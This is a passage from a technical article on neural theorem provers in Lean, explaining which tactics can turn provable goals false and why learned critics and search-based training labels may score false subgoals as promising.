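# False goals that learned proof critics rate as promising

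## Goals, tactics, critics and what "unprovable" means

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Lean is one of the most widely used, both by mathematicians and by people who train AI systems to prove theorems. These AI systems usually pair a language model that proposes proof steps with a search that tries them in Lean. Many also have a critic, a learned model that estimates how likely an unfinished piece of a proof is to be completed, or how far it is from being finished.

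Lean accepts any logically sound step, even one that replaces a provable goal with a false one. If the critic scores the false goal highly, the search spends time trying to prove it. If the critic's score is also used as a training reward, the prover learns to repeat that step.

### One short proof

Lean presents the work that remains as a list of goals. A goal consists of some variables, some hypotheses about them and a conclusion. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, give a small example about natural numbers, with the hypothesis h₀ to the left of the turnstile and the conclusion to its right:

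m, n, k : ℕ, h₀ : n ≤ m ⊢ n + k ≤ m + k

A tactic is a command that acts on a goal. According to the Lean reference manual, a tactic either fails or succeeds with a possibly empty sequence of new goals, the subgoals. Four tactics prove the example:

1. `induction k` leaves two subgoals. The base case is n + 0 ≤ m + 0. In the induction step, n + k ≤ m + k becomes a hypothesis and the conclusion is n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1.
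2. `exact h₀` closes the base case, which is just n ≤ m again. No subgoals remain on this branch.
3. `rw nat.succ_le_succ_iff` rewrites the other conclusion with a library theorem (a + 1 ≤ b + 1 exactly when a ≤ b), leaving n + k ≤ m + k.
4. `exact k_ih` closes that with the induction hypothesis.

This proof can be drawn as a tree, with the theorem at the root and a fork at the induction. The tactics build a proof term, which Lean's kernel, a small trusted checker, verifies. According to the manual, a faulty tactic can at worst produce a confusing error message, never an incorrect proof. So a false goal cannot make Lean accept a false theorem, but it can waste search effort and corrupt training.

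### Soundness runs one way

When a tactic turns a goal G into subgoals G₁, …, Gₙ, Lean guarantees one implication:

(G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ) ⇒ G

When a tactic splits a goal into subgoals, proofs of all the subgoals combine into a proof of the original goal. *Aesop* (Limperg and From, 2023), which describes a Lean tactic that runs its own search over user-supplied rules, calls such a step "provability-reflecting". A step of this kind can still turn a provable goal into subgoals that cannot all be proved.

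If the first tactic in the example had been `clear h₀`, it would have deleted the hypothesis n ≤ m. Lean would accept this, because a proof of n + k ≤ m + k for all natural numbers also covers those with n ≤ m. But the new goal would be false, with n = 1, m = 0 and k = 0 as a counterexample. The official Lean tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, warns that `generalize`, which replaces an expression with a variable, can also turn a true goal into a false one. For example, it can turn 2 + 3 = 5, which Lean proves by calculation, into 2 + x = 5.

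A tactic is safe if, whenever the original goal is provable, all the resulting subgoals are too. An unsafe tactic can turn a provable goal into subgoals that include an unprovable one. In *Provers/classical.ML*, a source file of the proof assistant Isabelle, Paulson asks that the premises and conclusion of a safe rule be logically equivalent. Splitting P ∧ Q into P and Q meets that standard, as do all four tactics in the proof above.

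Banning the unsafe tactics is impractical because ordinary mathematics needs them. To prove P ∨ Q, one normally has to pick a side, and to prove that a number with some property exists, one normally has to name it. The chosen side or number can be wrong, so Lean accepting a step is not evidence that the goal is still provable.

Limperg and From point out that in a working prover, safety also depends on which rules the search has. If it has a rule that proves P ∧ Q in one step, but no rules for P or Q alone, then splitting the conjunction loses a proof that the search would otherwise have found. Both halves still have proofs in Lean, but that particular prover can't find them. A reward designer needs to distinguish this case from a goal that has no proof in Lean.

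### False, refuted, unprovable, unresolved

Write x for a goal's variables, H(x) for its hypotheses taken together and C(x) for its conclusion. The goal asserts that C(x) holds for every x satisfying H(x). To refute it is to prove

∃x (H(x) ∧ ¬C(x))

A counterexample must satisfy the hypotheses and violate the conclusion. The values n = 1, m = 0, k = 0 violate the conclusion of the example theorem, but they do not refute the theorem because they also violate the hypothesis n ≤ m. After `clear h₀` removes that hypothesis, the same values are a counterexample. Proving that the hypotheses imply ¬C(x) is not enough to show that a goal is false. If the hypotheses are contradictory, no x satisfies H(x), so both that implication and the original goal hold trivially, and the goal is provable.

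| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False | Some values satisfy every hypothesis and violate the conclusion | 2 + x = 5, for a natural number x |
| Refuted | A checked counterexample, or a checked proof of the negation, shows that the goal is false | The same goal, after Lean has checked x = 0 |
| Unprovable | The system contains no proof of the goal | Every refuted goal, if the system is consistent |
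| Unresolved | The budget ran out with neither a proof nor a refutation | A goal on which the search timed out |

A refuted goal is unprovable because a proof of it would also apply to the counterexample, which would be a contradiction. But an unprovable goal can't always be refuted, because some statements are independent, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute them. The standard example is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. The usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, neither prove nor refute it.

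Independence is less of a worry for many everyday goals. If the variables are natural numbers, and a program can evaluate the hypotheses and the conclusion at any given values, then every false goal has a refutation: a counterexample is a finite list of numbers and checking it is a calculation. A goal of this kind may be true and unprovable, but it cannot be false and irrefutable. (The smallest counterexample may of course be far too large for anyone to find.)

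Failing to find a proof does not show that none exists. Theorem proving in predicate logic is undecidable, as the Isabelle reference manual notes, so no algorithm can tell for every statement whether a proof exists. A search through all possible proofs would eventually find one if it existed, but there is no general point at which one can stop searching and conclude that there is none.

Real provers stop much sooner, and their labels can make unresolved goals sound unprovable. Aesop marks a goal "stuck" when it has exhausted the rules it was using. Lample and colleagues mark a goal "invalid" when the proof assistant rejects every tactic that their model sampled, or when each accepted tactic leads to an invalid subgoal. In *Aristotle*, the Harmonic Team (2025) describe a prover that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They trained its critic partly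 on goals "disproven or unproven after significant effort", a category that includes both refuted and unresolved goals.

### One bad subgoal is enough

A search tries several tactics on each goal and needs only one of them to work. A tactic works only if every one of its subgoals has a proof. The search tree is usually called an and/or tree, with "or" referring to the choice between tactics and "and" to the subgoals that must all be proved.

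For the goal 2 ≤ 5 ∨ 5 ≤ 2, one tactic picks the left side and leaves 2 ≤ 5, while another picks the right side and leaves 5 ≤ 2. The second tactic cannot succeed because 5 ≤ 2 is false, but the parent goal can still be proved with the first. A tactic succeeds only if all its subgoals are proved, so a tactic with nine proved subgoals and one false one fails just as a tactic with ten false subgoals does.

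A refuted subgoal shows that the tactic step that produced it cannot lead to a proof, but it does not by itself show that the parent goal is unprovable. The exception is a safe tactic, which by definition produces only provable subgoals when the parent is provable. If a subgoal it produces is refuted, the parent is unprovable too.

Lample and colleagues build the "and" into their arithmetic. They read a goal's value as the probability that the prover can solve it, treat the subgoals as independent for simplicity, and multiply:

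v(G) = v(G₁) × … × v(Gₙ)

A tactic's value is the product of its subgoals' values, so a single false subgoal makes it zero if the values are correct. But if a critic rates a false subgoal at 0.9 and a true one at 0.8, the tactic's value is 0.72, and it looks promising until enough failures accumulate below it in the search tree.

Aristotle's search rule has a related weakness. It picks the most promising action and then works on the most difficult of the resulting goals, so as to attack the bottleneck first. This is sensible if the scores are right, but a false subgoal with a high score looks easy, so the rule tends to leave it until last, after the search has spent compute on the other subgoals.

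### Goals that share a metavariable

Some tactics leave a value open. *LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025) gives the example of proving 2 ≤ 5 by transitivity, which produces the goals 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5. The symbol ?m is a metavariable, a placeholder for a value the prover will choose later. As the Lean community's *MetaM* chapter explains, a metavariable stands for the same expression wherever it occurs, so solving one goal can change another. Choosing 7 for ?m solves the first goal but turns the second into 7 ≤ 5, which is false.

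The question "is ?m ≤ 5 false?" therefore has no useful answer on its own. If m were an ordinary variable, the goal would cover every m, and m = 6 would refute it. Because ?m is a metavariable, the prover chooses its value, and 6 is just a poor choice. Checking goals separately can also make an unprovable pair look provable. For example, 5 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 2 each have solutions, but no number satisfies both.

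The goals need judging together. Suppose they share the variables x and the hypotheses H(x), have conclusions C₁, …, Cₖ, and allow the choice of m to depend on x. A refutation must then prove

∃x (H(x) ∧ ∀m (¬C₁(x, m) ∨ … ∨ ¬Cₖ(x, m)))

In words, for some admissible x, every choice of m makes at least one conclusion false. Proving this is harder than finding a counterexample to a single goal, because the proof must rule out every m.

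Provers handle the coupling in different ways. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), an open Lean prover, merges sibling goals that share a metavariable and separates them once a tactic has fixed its value. When a rule sets ?m to some value a in one goal, Aesop copies the other goal, replaces ?m with a, and adds the copy as an extra subgoal of that rule. If no other metavariables remain, the copy is an ordinary goal that one can test for falsity, but a refutation rules out only that choice of a.

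### What a critic is for

A critic, also called a value function, maps a goal to a number. In Lample and colleagues' system, the number is the probability the model gives to "provable" when choosing between the output words "provable" and "unprovable". Kripner and Straka's critic predicts the depth of the remaining proof, as a negative number. The score in AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, also reflects proof length, because each step carries a small penalty such as −1, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026).

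The ideal score for a false goal is a probability of zero or an infinite distance. Kripner and Straka's critic spreads its prediction over a finite set of bins, so it cannot represent an infinite distance.

*Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) describes many prover components as scorers that estimate whether a move is likely to lead to a proof within the remaining budget. These scores don't measure truth directly, so a low score may only mean that a true goal is hard for this prover.

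Critics were first used to order a search, and they clearly help with that. When Lample and colleagues removed their critic, the share of identities proved in Equations, their simplified environment for equalities and inequalities, fell from 78.1% to 65.6%. But they also explain why theorem proving is a harder setting for this kind of guidance than the board games it came from. A sub-optimal move in chess or Go does not necessarily lose, so exploring the positions after it can still provide information. In theorem proving, they write, tactics frequently produce subgoals that "can no longer be proved", and the model wastes significant search budget on them. They had watched many searches, but this is a remark in their introduction, not a measured rate.

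Proof search can be treated as a two-player game in which the prover picks a tactic and an opponent picks which subgoal to contest. Lample and colleagues point out that standard game search may then neglect an unlikely but critical reply, "a subgoal that looks easy but is impossible to solve". Their own algorithm therefore descends into all of a tactic's subgoals at once, though it still relies on the critic for those it has not yet expanded.

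During a search, a bad score only wastes time, because the parent goal and other tactics are still available and the kernel rejects any incorrect proof. The second use of a critic, supplying a training reward, lacks these safeguards. If training rewards a tactic for raising the critic's score, and the critic scores a false subgoal higher than its provable parent, the tactic that produced the false subgoal becomes more likely on the next theorem as well.

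Even without a learned critic it is easy to miss this case. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, reward individual tactics using Lean's own error reports. They interpret the scheme through an ideal value V, the probability that the proof so far can still become a complete one. If q is the chance that the next tactic raises no error, their model gives

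V(after) = V(before) / q

Since q is at most 1, V never falls in the model while Lean reports no errors. This is right on average over all the error-free tactics the prover might pick next, but it can fail for individual tactics. For example, `clear h₀` raises no error and takes V from a positive value to zero. Kim and Yun offer the model as a conceptual guide and claim no guarantee from it. They also show a failed olympiad proof in which their scheme penalises only the final, failing tactic and not the accepted steps that led nowhere.

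## Tactics that can make a provable goal false

An unsafe tactic makes a provable goal false by strengthening the conclusion or by removing information that the proof needed. Deleting the hypothesis n ≤ m with `clear h₀`, as in the earlier example, removes information. Picking one side of P ∨ Q strengthens the conclusion, because the original proof may have relied on P for some values and on Q for others. *MPS-Prover* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists tactics that oversimplify the conditions and leave something unprovable as a common failure of provers that work one tactic at a time.

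Most tactics can be classified by whether a counterexample to a subgoal always leads to a counterexample to the original goal. If it does, the tactic can't turn a true goal into a false one. Induction meets this condition, because if the step from n to n + 1 fails at n = 6, the original statement fails at 7. `clear` can make a true goal false, because the values that refute the subgoal may violate the hypothesis that `clear` deleted.

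### Unsafe tactics, with a witness for each

In this table, n, m, k and y are natural numbers, x and a are real numbers, and f is a function from natural numbers to natural numbers. Every goal in the "before" column is true. The last column gives values that satisfy the new goal's hypotheses but make its conclusion false.

| Tactic | Goal before | Goal after | Witness of falsity |
|---|---|---|---|
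| `exfalso` | x > 1 ⊢ x² > 1 | x > 1 ⊢ False | x = 2 |
| `left` | ⊢ n = 0 ∨ n > 0 | ⊢ n = 0 | n = 1 |
| `exists 2` | ⊢ ∃ k, k * k = 9 | ⊢ 2 * 2 = 9 | None needed, since 4 ≠ 9 |
| `suffices h : x ≤ x^2 by linarith` | ⊢ x ≤ x² + 1 | ⊢ x ≤ x² | x = 1/2 |
| `apply dvd_mul_of_dvd_right` | ⊢ 2 ∣ 2 * n | ⊢ 2 ∣ n | n = 1 |
| `congr` | ⊢ abs (-x) = abs x | ⊢ -x = x | x = 1 |
| `rw [div_self]` | ⊢ a / a * a = a | ⊢ 1 * a = a and ⊢ a ≠ 0 | a = 0, for the second goal |
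| `generalize 2 * n = m` | ⊢ Even (2 * n) | ⊢ Even m | m = 1 |
| `cases n % 2` | ⊢ n % 2 < 2 | ⊢ 0 < 2 and ⊢ k + 1 < 2 | k = 1, for the second goal |
| `specialize h 2` | h : ∀ k, f k = 0 ⊢ f 3 = 0 | h : f 2 = 0 ⊢ f 3 = 0 | f is 1 at 3 and 0 elsewhere |
| `clear_value y` | y := 2 ⊢ y + 1 = 3 | ⊢ y + 1 = 3 | y = 0 |

The examples follow the descriptions of these commands in the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Reference*. The theorems in the `apply` and `rw` rows come from Lean's mathematical library.

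`congr` reduces f(a) = f(b) to a = b. This is harmless if f never sends different inputs to the same output, but absolute value sends both 1 and −1 to 1. In an example from the Lean Language Reference, `congr` reduces f (g (x + y)) = f (g (y + x)) to the goals x = y and y = x, which are false when x = 0 and y = 1. `congr 2` stops at the true goal x + y = y + x.

Rewriting with `rw` is normally safe, since it replaces a term with an equal one. But the theorem `div_self` gives a / a = 1 only for a ≠ 0, so Lean adds a ≠ 0 as an extra goal. This condition can be stronger than necessary, because Lean's library defines 0 / 0 as 0 and the original goal can therefore hold at a = 0 too.

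Some tactics in the next table are safe in some uses and unsafe in others, so a system that classifies tactics by name alone will misclassify some of those uses.

| Safe use | Effect | Related unsafe use |
|---|---|---|
| `intro` | Moves a variable or an "if" condition into the hypotheses | None |
| `constructor` on P ∧ Q | Leaves P and Q as separate goals | On P ∨ Q it picks P |
| `cases h`, where h : P ∨ Q | Leaves one goal that assumes P and one that assumes Q | `cases e` on an expression e |
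| `by_cases h : p` | Leaves one goal that assumes p and one that assumes ¬p | None |
| `by_contra h` | Assumes the negated conclusion and asks for False | None, if later steps keep h |
| `rw` with an unconditional equation | Replaces equals with equals | Rewriting under a side condition |
| `induction n` on a variable | Leaves a base case and a step | `induction e` on an expression e |
| `omega`, `decide` | Proves the goal or fails | None, since no subgoals remain |

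### `exfalso` and `by_contra`

`exfalso` replaces the conclusion with False and leaves the hypotheses alone. For a goal with hypotheses H(x) and conclusion C(x), it makes this change:

before: ∀x (H(x) → C(x))

after: ∀x ¬H(x)

The `exfalso` tactic replaces the conclusion with `False`. The new goal is true only if no values satisfy the hypotheses, so `exfalso` keeps a provable goal true exactly when the hypotheses contradict each other. Otherwise, any values that satisfy the hypotheses refute the new goal, whatever the old conclusion was. If the only hypothesis is x > 1, for example, x = 2 refutes the new goal.

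Contradictory hypotheses are common in real proofs. A proof by cases often has a branch that can't occur, such as one with n < 0 for a natural number n, and `exfalso` is a normal way to finish it. Penalizing every use of the tactic would therefore lower the scores of good proofs.

Checking proof scripts for the word `exfalso` would also miss some bad uses, because other tactics call `exfalso` without naming it in the script. According to the Lean Language Reference, `apply_assumption` tries it when nothing else matches. If one of the assumptions is P → ¬Q, this can leave P and Q as two new goals. P and Q can't both hold under that assumption, so at least one of the new goals is false unless the hypotheses were already contradictory.

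`by_contra h` also asks for False, but it first adds the negation of the old conclusion as a hypothesis. *Tactics*, a table of Lean commands for a course, shows the difference: from ⊢ P, `by_contra h` leaves h : ¬P ⊢ False. A counterexample to the new goal must satisfy

H(x) ∧ ¬C(x)

which is exactly what a counterexample to the original goal must satisfy. `by_contra` therefore can't create one. On x > 1 ⊢ x² > 1, it leaves the hypotheses x > 1 and ¬(x² > 1), and x = 2 is no longer a counterexample because it violates the second hypothesis.

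According to the documentation of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, the variant `by_contra!` uses classical reasoning, the principle that a statement holds if its negation leads to a contradiction. Deriving the old goal from the new one requires this principle. The other direction does not, because a proof of P immediately refutes ¬P. The two goals are equivalent in classical logic, so the tactic is safe.

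Liang and colleagues write that proof by contradiction can make a theorem unprovable if the prover misapplies it. `by_contra` can't do this on its own. The cause would have to be a different command, such as `exfalso`, or a later step that drops the negated conclusion. For example, deleting the negated conclusion `h` after `by_contra h` leaves the same goal as `exfalso`.

### Choosing a side, a value or a lemma

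Every natural number n satisfies n = 0 ∨ n > 0, but which side holds depends on n, so choosing a side immediately makes the goal false. `left` leaves n = 0, which fails at 1, and `right` leaves n > 0, which fails at 0. The proof has to split on n first, after which the same tactics become necessary, `left` in the zero case and `right` in the other.

Choosing the wrong value for an existential goal can also make it false. If the goal is to find a k with k * k = 9, `exists 2` leaves the false goal 2 * 2 = 9, while `exists 3` works. In harder cases the right value depends on other variables, and a prover that chooses a fixed number too early can only recover by backtracking.

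Lemmas are more treacherous because a false one can make the rest of the proof look finished. With `have h : x ≤ x^2`, Lean asks for a proof of the lemma and for a proof of x ≤ x² + 1 with the lemma as an extra hypothesis. One call to an arithmetic tactic closes the main goal. What remains is short and false. (The general habit of giving away too much in an inequality is a frequent source of such lemmas.)

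Whether this lemma is false depends on the type of x, because x ≤ x² holds for every integer but fails for real numbers strictly between 0 and 1. The two versions of the goal can look identical apart from the declaration of x, so any system that judges the step has to use the types as well as the formula.

`apply` belongs with lemmas because it replaces the goal with the chosen theorem's hypotheses. In the table, the theorem "if a divides b, then a divides c * b" matches the goal 2 ∣ 2 * n, but applying it leaves 2 ∣ n, without the factor of 2 that made the original goal true. No list of tactic names can label `apply` correctly, because its effect depends on the theorem and the goal.

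### Case splits that keep or lose information

`by_cases h : p` can waste work if p is useless, but it can't make a provable goal false. Both branches keep the original conclusion and all the hypotheses, and each gets one more hypothesis, so a proof of the original goal works unchanged in both. If p is impossible, one branch has contradictory hypotheses and is easy to prove.

The same reasoning applies to `cases h` for a hypothesis `h : P ∨ Q`, where the prover must handle both possibilities. `left` looks similar in a proof script, but it chooses which side of a disjunction in the goal to prove, and that choice can be wrong.

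Splitting on an expression can also make a provable goal false. The Lean Language Reference explains that `cases e` replaces e with a new variable in the goal and then splits on that variable. In the example n % 2 < 2, the remainder n % 2 becomes an arbitrary natural number, so the nonzero case requires a proof that k + 1 < 2 for every k. This new goal is false because it omits the fact that k + 1 was a remainder after division by 2.

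Writing `cases h : n % 2` avoids the loss because it adds `h : n % 2 = k + 1` to the nonzero case. Setting k = 1 would then require `n % 2 = 2`, which is impossible, so k = 1 is no longer a counterexample. A few extra characters also prevent the loss with other tactics. `clear_value` has an option that keeps the defining equation, and `have h2 := h 2` keeps the general hypothesis that `specialize h 2` would replace.

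### Stuck is not the same as false

A prover can also get nowhere on a goal that is true. A function that builds up its answer in an extra argument, called an accumulator, gives a good example. The Lean Language Reference defines a fast way to reverse a list, which moves elements one at a time onto an accumulator `acc`:

go acc [] = acc

go acc (a :: xs) = go (a :: acc) xs

Here a :: xs is the list with first element a and remaining elements xs. The slow version reverses xs and then appends a at the end. To show that the two agree, one proves

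go acc xs = slowReverse xs ++ acc

where ++ joins two lists. Suppose the prover runs `induction xs` and leaves `acc` fixed. The induction hypothesis is then go acc xs = slowReverse xs ++ acc, for that one accumulator. After unfolding the definitions, the goal in the step is

go (a :: acc) xs = (slowReverse xs ++ [a]) ++ acc

The accumulator has changed from acc to a :: acc, so the induction hypothesis doesn't apply. Repeating the same kind of induction leads to the same problem. The goal is still true because the theorem is true. For example, with a = 1, xs = [2, 3] and acc = [9], both sides equal [3, 2, 1, 9].

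No search will find a counterexample to this goal, and nobody can prove its negation. The prover needs either to use `induction xs generalizing acc`, which gives an induction hypothesis for every accumulator, including `a :: acc`, or to prove the general theorem separately and apply it. Until it does one of these, the goal is unresolved, and a designer who treats it as refuted would penalise a step that lost nothing logically.

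A proof can get stuck even without induction. Limperg and From describe a rewriting rule that turns [x] ++ xs into x :: xs. The two lists are equal, so the rule can't make a goal false. But it removes the ++ symbol, and they point out that rules about joining lists then no longer match.

### Generalising too far

Proving something more general often fixes a stuck induction, but this is where provers are most likely to take unsafe steps. `induction xs generalizing acc` is safe because `acc` was already an arbitrary list. `generalize 2 * n = m` has a similar name but is unsafe because it replaces 2 * n, which was not arbitrary, with an arbitrary number `m`.

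In Lean, `generalize h : 2 * n = m` replaces 2 * n with m and keeps the equation as a hypothesis h, so m = 1 is no longer a counterexample. This makes the step safe, but it can spoil an induction on m. In the induction step, h becomes 2 * n = m + 1, while the induction hypothesis says that m is even if 2 * n = m. The two equations can't both hold, so the induction hypothesis is useless and the prover may get stuck. Dropping the equation makes the induction hypothesis usable but risks a false goal.

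Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore faced this trade-off in the 1970s, when they built some of the first provers that could do inductions automatically. Before an induction, their prover looked for an expression that occurred in several places and replaced it with a variable. This was often a good idea. To prove that reversing a list twice gives back the original, a first induction leads to the goal

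rev (rev xs ++ [a]) = a :: rev (rev xs)

Replacing `rev xs` with a new variable `ys` gives `rev (ys ++ [a]) = a :: rev ys`, which is true and easy to prove by induction.

The goal `sort (sort xs) = sort xs` means that sorting a sorted list changes nothing. Replacing `sort xs` with a new variable `ys` gives `sort ys = ys`, which is false for `ys = [2, 1]`. The original goal is true because `sort xs` is always in order, but `ys` can be any list.

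Boyer and Moore addressed this by letting users supply facts about particular functions, which the prover attaches when it generalises. If the user has proved that `sort xs` is always in order, the new goal becomes "if ys is in order, then sort ys = ys", which is true. The prover drops the equation `ys = sort xs` but keeps the property that matters. This method depends on somebody having thought of the right property in advance. ACL2, the successor to their early provers, still generalises before induction and lets users switch this off for a particular goal.

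Overgeneralisation is thus a classic mistake of automated induction, much older than learned provers. A language model repeats it when it proposes `generalize` without keeping the equation, and a critic that rates the shorter goal higher rewards the mistake.

### Invertible rules

Invertibility is the standard way logicians separate steps that lose information from steps that don't. In the sequent calculus, a formal system for writing proofs, each rule has premises and a conclusion. A rule is invertible if its premises are all provable whenever its conclusion is. A prover works backwards from conclusion to premises, so "invertible" here means the same as "safe".

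The rule that reduces P ∨ Q to P is not invertible, unlike the rule that reduces P ∧ Q to P and Q. But a classical sequent can have several conclusions, of which at least one must hold, so a better rule for disjunction replaces P ∨ Q with the two conclusions P and Q. This rule is invertible because it keeps both disjuncts instead of choosing one.

A Lean goal has only one conclusion, so a tactic that reduces a disjunction to one side loses the other side unless it keeps it in another form, such as a negated hypothesis. *Computer Supported Modeling and Reasoning*, by Basin and Wolff, uses a rule that proves P ∨ Q by assuming ¬Q and proving P. Applied to n = 0 ∨ n > 0, the rule leaves ¬(n > 0) ⊢ n = 0, which is true. The `left` tactic leaves n = 0 without the hypothesis, and that goal is false.

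Their example is (α → β) ∨ (β → α), which holds in classical logic for any propositions α and β. But α → β is false when α is true and β is false, and β → α is false in the opposite case, so choosing either side at the start produces a false goal. A prover that first assumes ¬(α → β) can prove β → α without making any choice.

The same idea works for quantifiers. Given a hypothesis ∀x P(x), a prover can add the instance P(2) and keep the original. The Isabelle manual calls such a rule unsafe "in a different sense", because the prover can add instances forever. Because predicate logic is undecidable, no complete search can take only safe steps and always end.

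This treatment is hard to apply to choosing a lemma. Lean can keep the original goal as a fallback, but no general rule guarantees that a newly proposed lemma is true.

### What the labels in Aesop and Isabelle are good for

Aesop and Isabelle both ask users to label rules as safe or unsafe. Aesop applies safe rules at once and never returns to the original goal, but after an unsafe rule it keeps that goal in its queue. By default, splitting a conjunction in the conclusion or a disjunction in the hypotheses is safe. Choosing a side of a disjunction in the conclusion is unsafe, and so is replacing ∃x P(x) with P(?x).

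Each unsafe rule in Aesop also has a percentage. Limperg and From give the choice of a disjunct 50% and the application of a local hypothesis 75%. Aesop multiplies these along a branch, so a goal that it reaches through one step of each kind gets a priority of 37.5%. Limperg and From describe the percentage as a rough estimate of how likely the rule is to lead to a proof. Whoever writes the rule guesses the percentage before seeing the goal, and it does not measure whether a particular subgoal is true.

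Isabelle uses its labels in a similar way. Its automatic prover `blast` limits the number of unsafe steps, starting at zero and raising the limit to 20 by default. The manual classifies nearly every rule of classical first-order logic as safe. The exceptions include choosing a disjunct, supplying a value for an existential, and replacing a universal hypothesis with one of its instances.

But the manual also describes the distinction as "vague", and as perhaps only a way to give some rules priority. It notes that splitting a disjunctive hypothesis could be called unsafe because repeated splits can produce exponentially many subgoals, and it classes induction rules as unsafe because inductive proofs are hard to set up automatically. Neither reason concerns false goals. Isabelle also treats a rule as unsafe unless someone marks it as safe, so an "unsafe" label may just mean that nobody has classified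 the rule.

Some of this reflects how people arrived at the rule sets. In a mailing-list exchange with Maurer and Makarius, Paulson recalls experimenting with different set-ups in the 1990s, largely on first-order problems and set theory, and admits that finding the best one would take many more experiments. Such experiments are a sensible way to tune a search, but a weak basis for deciding which steps to penalize.

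If the original goal was provable and tactics are correctly labeled as safe or unsafe, a system with limited time for falsity checks could run those checks only after unsafe tactics, since only those can introduce a false subgoal. An unsafe tactic doesn't always introduce one. For example, `exfalso` is harmless in an impossible branch, and `left` is harmless on a disjunction whose left side is true.

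Metavariables can also make a rule's safe label wrong during the proof. Limperg and From give the example of two goals, ?x and β → ?x, where the first has hypotheses α and β available. Proof by assumption is usually harmless, but closing the first goal with α turns the second into β → α, which may be unprovable, while closing it with β leaves the trivial β → β. Aesop therefore treats any safe rule that assigns a metavariable as unsafe, with a 90% success probability.

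The labels also don't measure how useful a step is. Liang and colleagues score tactics by hand, by how much they expect each to advance a proof. Induction and well-judged proof by contradiction get high scores, while routine simplifiers such as `norm_num` get low ones. These scores may well help a search, but they can't replace safety labels, because a tactic can restructure a goal in a promising way and still make it false.

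For a prover that writes ordinary Lean, the most reliable way to label each step would be to compare the goals before and after it. This comparison shows a missing hypothesis, a lost equation, a new side condition or a disjunction replaced by one of its sides, even when `apply_assumption` or another compound tactic made the change.

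## Why learned critics score false goals highly

A critic learns what a hopeless goal looks like from its training labels, which usually come from a prover's own attempts. The prover runs out of budget without finding a proof both when a goal is false and when it is true but too hard. Some training recipes give both kinds of goal the same label. Others keep only goals with finished proofs, so the critic never trains on a false goal.

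### Labels from the prover's own search

Lample and colleagues label goals after each search. A goal with a proof gets 1. An "invalid" goal, where every sampled tactic fails or leads to an invalid subgoal, gets 0. Any other goal gets an estimate from the search if it was visited often enough, and otherwise gets no label.

A false goal therefore gets 0 only if the prover runs out of tactics that Lean accepts, and Lean accepts plenty of tactics on false goals. For example, n + k ≤ m + k is false without the hypothesis n ≤ m, but Lean accepts `induction k`, which leaves a false base case and a true induction step. Lean also accepts rewriting n + k as k + n, and a prover can add true facts to the hypotheses indefinitely. None of these steps brings a proof closer, but a single accepted tactic keeps the goal from counting as invalid, as long as none of the tactic's subgoals counts as invalid yet.

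The goal then gets the search estimate. For each tactic, the search keeps a running average of the values it found below that tactic, and the label is the average for the tactic t* that the search currently prefers:

label(G) = W(G, t*) / N(G, t*)

N is the number of visits and W is the sum of their values. Each value is the product of the critic's own scores for the unfinished goals at the edge of the tree. Because tactics are sound, if the goal at the top is false, at least one of those unfinished goals must be false too. The label for the false goal at the top therefore depends on the critic's score for another false goal.

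Suppose the critic gives 0.7 to the false base case n + 0 ≤ m + 0 and 0.95 to the true induction step. The product, 0.665, goes into the training label for their false parent goal.

When Lean rejects everything the model proposes for a goal, that visit counts as 0 and lowers the goal's label. If 5 of 20 visits end this way and the other 15 return 0.665, the label falls to about 0.5. More search would probably lower it further, but the search stops when it reaches its budget or finds a proof by another route. For a provable goal, one success replaces all the estimates with a 1. This prover never tries to refute goals, so a false goal's estimates are never replaced with a 0 in the same way.

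The label 0 can also be wrong, because a provable goal gets it whenever the model fails to sample a tactic that works. This mistake is easier to correct. Lample and colleagues keep training on fresh searches and discard the oldest labels, so the 0 can change to a 1 if a later search finds a proof.

### Labelling every unsolved goal as 0

One simple repair would be to give 0 to every goal without a proof. False goals would then always get the right label. Lample and colleagues tested this rule, which they took from an earlier prover, and compared it with their own labels and with a search that had no critic. The table gives the percentage of theorems proved. (Metamath is a proof system whose only rule is substitution.)

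| Test set | Search estimates | 0 for every unsolved goal | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 78.1 | 63.1 | 65.6 |
| Metamath, validation | 68.6 | 67.6 | 64.8 |
| Metamath, test | 57.4 | 57.4 | 52.2 |

On Equations, the repair did more harm than removing the critic. The test set has only 160 identities, so the gap between 63.1% and 65.6% is four identities and could easily be chance. The gap between 63.1% and 78.1% is 24 identities, which is less likely to be chance.

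Lample and colleagues call the rule too pessimistic. Every identity in the set is true, but their model could prove at most 36% of them before it began learning from its own searches, so early in training the rule labels many true goals 0. Successful searches add more 0s, because a search stops at its first proof and leaves other promising goals unfinished. Many of those goals are also true, since rewriting an identity with, for example, A + B = B + A keeps it true.

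The error can also reinforce itself. A low score steers the search away from a hard but provable goal, so it stays unsolved and gets another 0.

On Metamath, the same rule lowered performance by one percentage point on the validation set and made no difference on the test set, so the harm depends on the setting. But the Equations result is a good reason not to treat goals as false just because they have no proof yet. A designer who wants to label false goals 0 needs some evidence that they are false.

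### Ranking a goal above its siblings

*InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trains its critic on pairs of proof states. A state is everything left to prove at one point in the proof, and the label for each pair records only which state should score higher. The method comes from chatbot training, where people compare two answers instead of grading each one.

There are two kinds of ranked pair. A path pair consists of two states from a successful proof, with the later one ranked higher. A sibling pair consists of a state on the successful path and a lower-ranked state that the search reached from the same parent but did not turn into a proof.

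The sibling pairs rest on the explicit assumption that every sibling can be proved. Wu and colleagues write that "we can always generate a proof" by going from the sibling to the state on the path and then on to the end. On this assumption, the sibling is one step further from the end than the state on the path.

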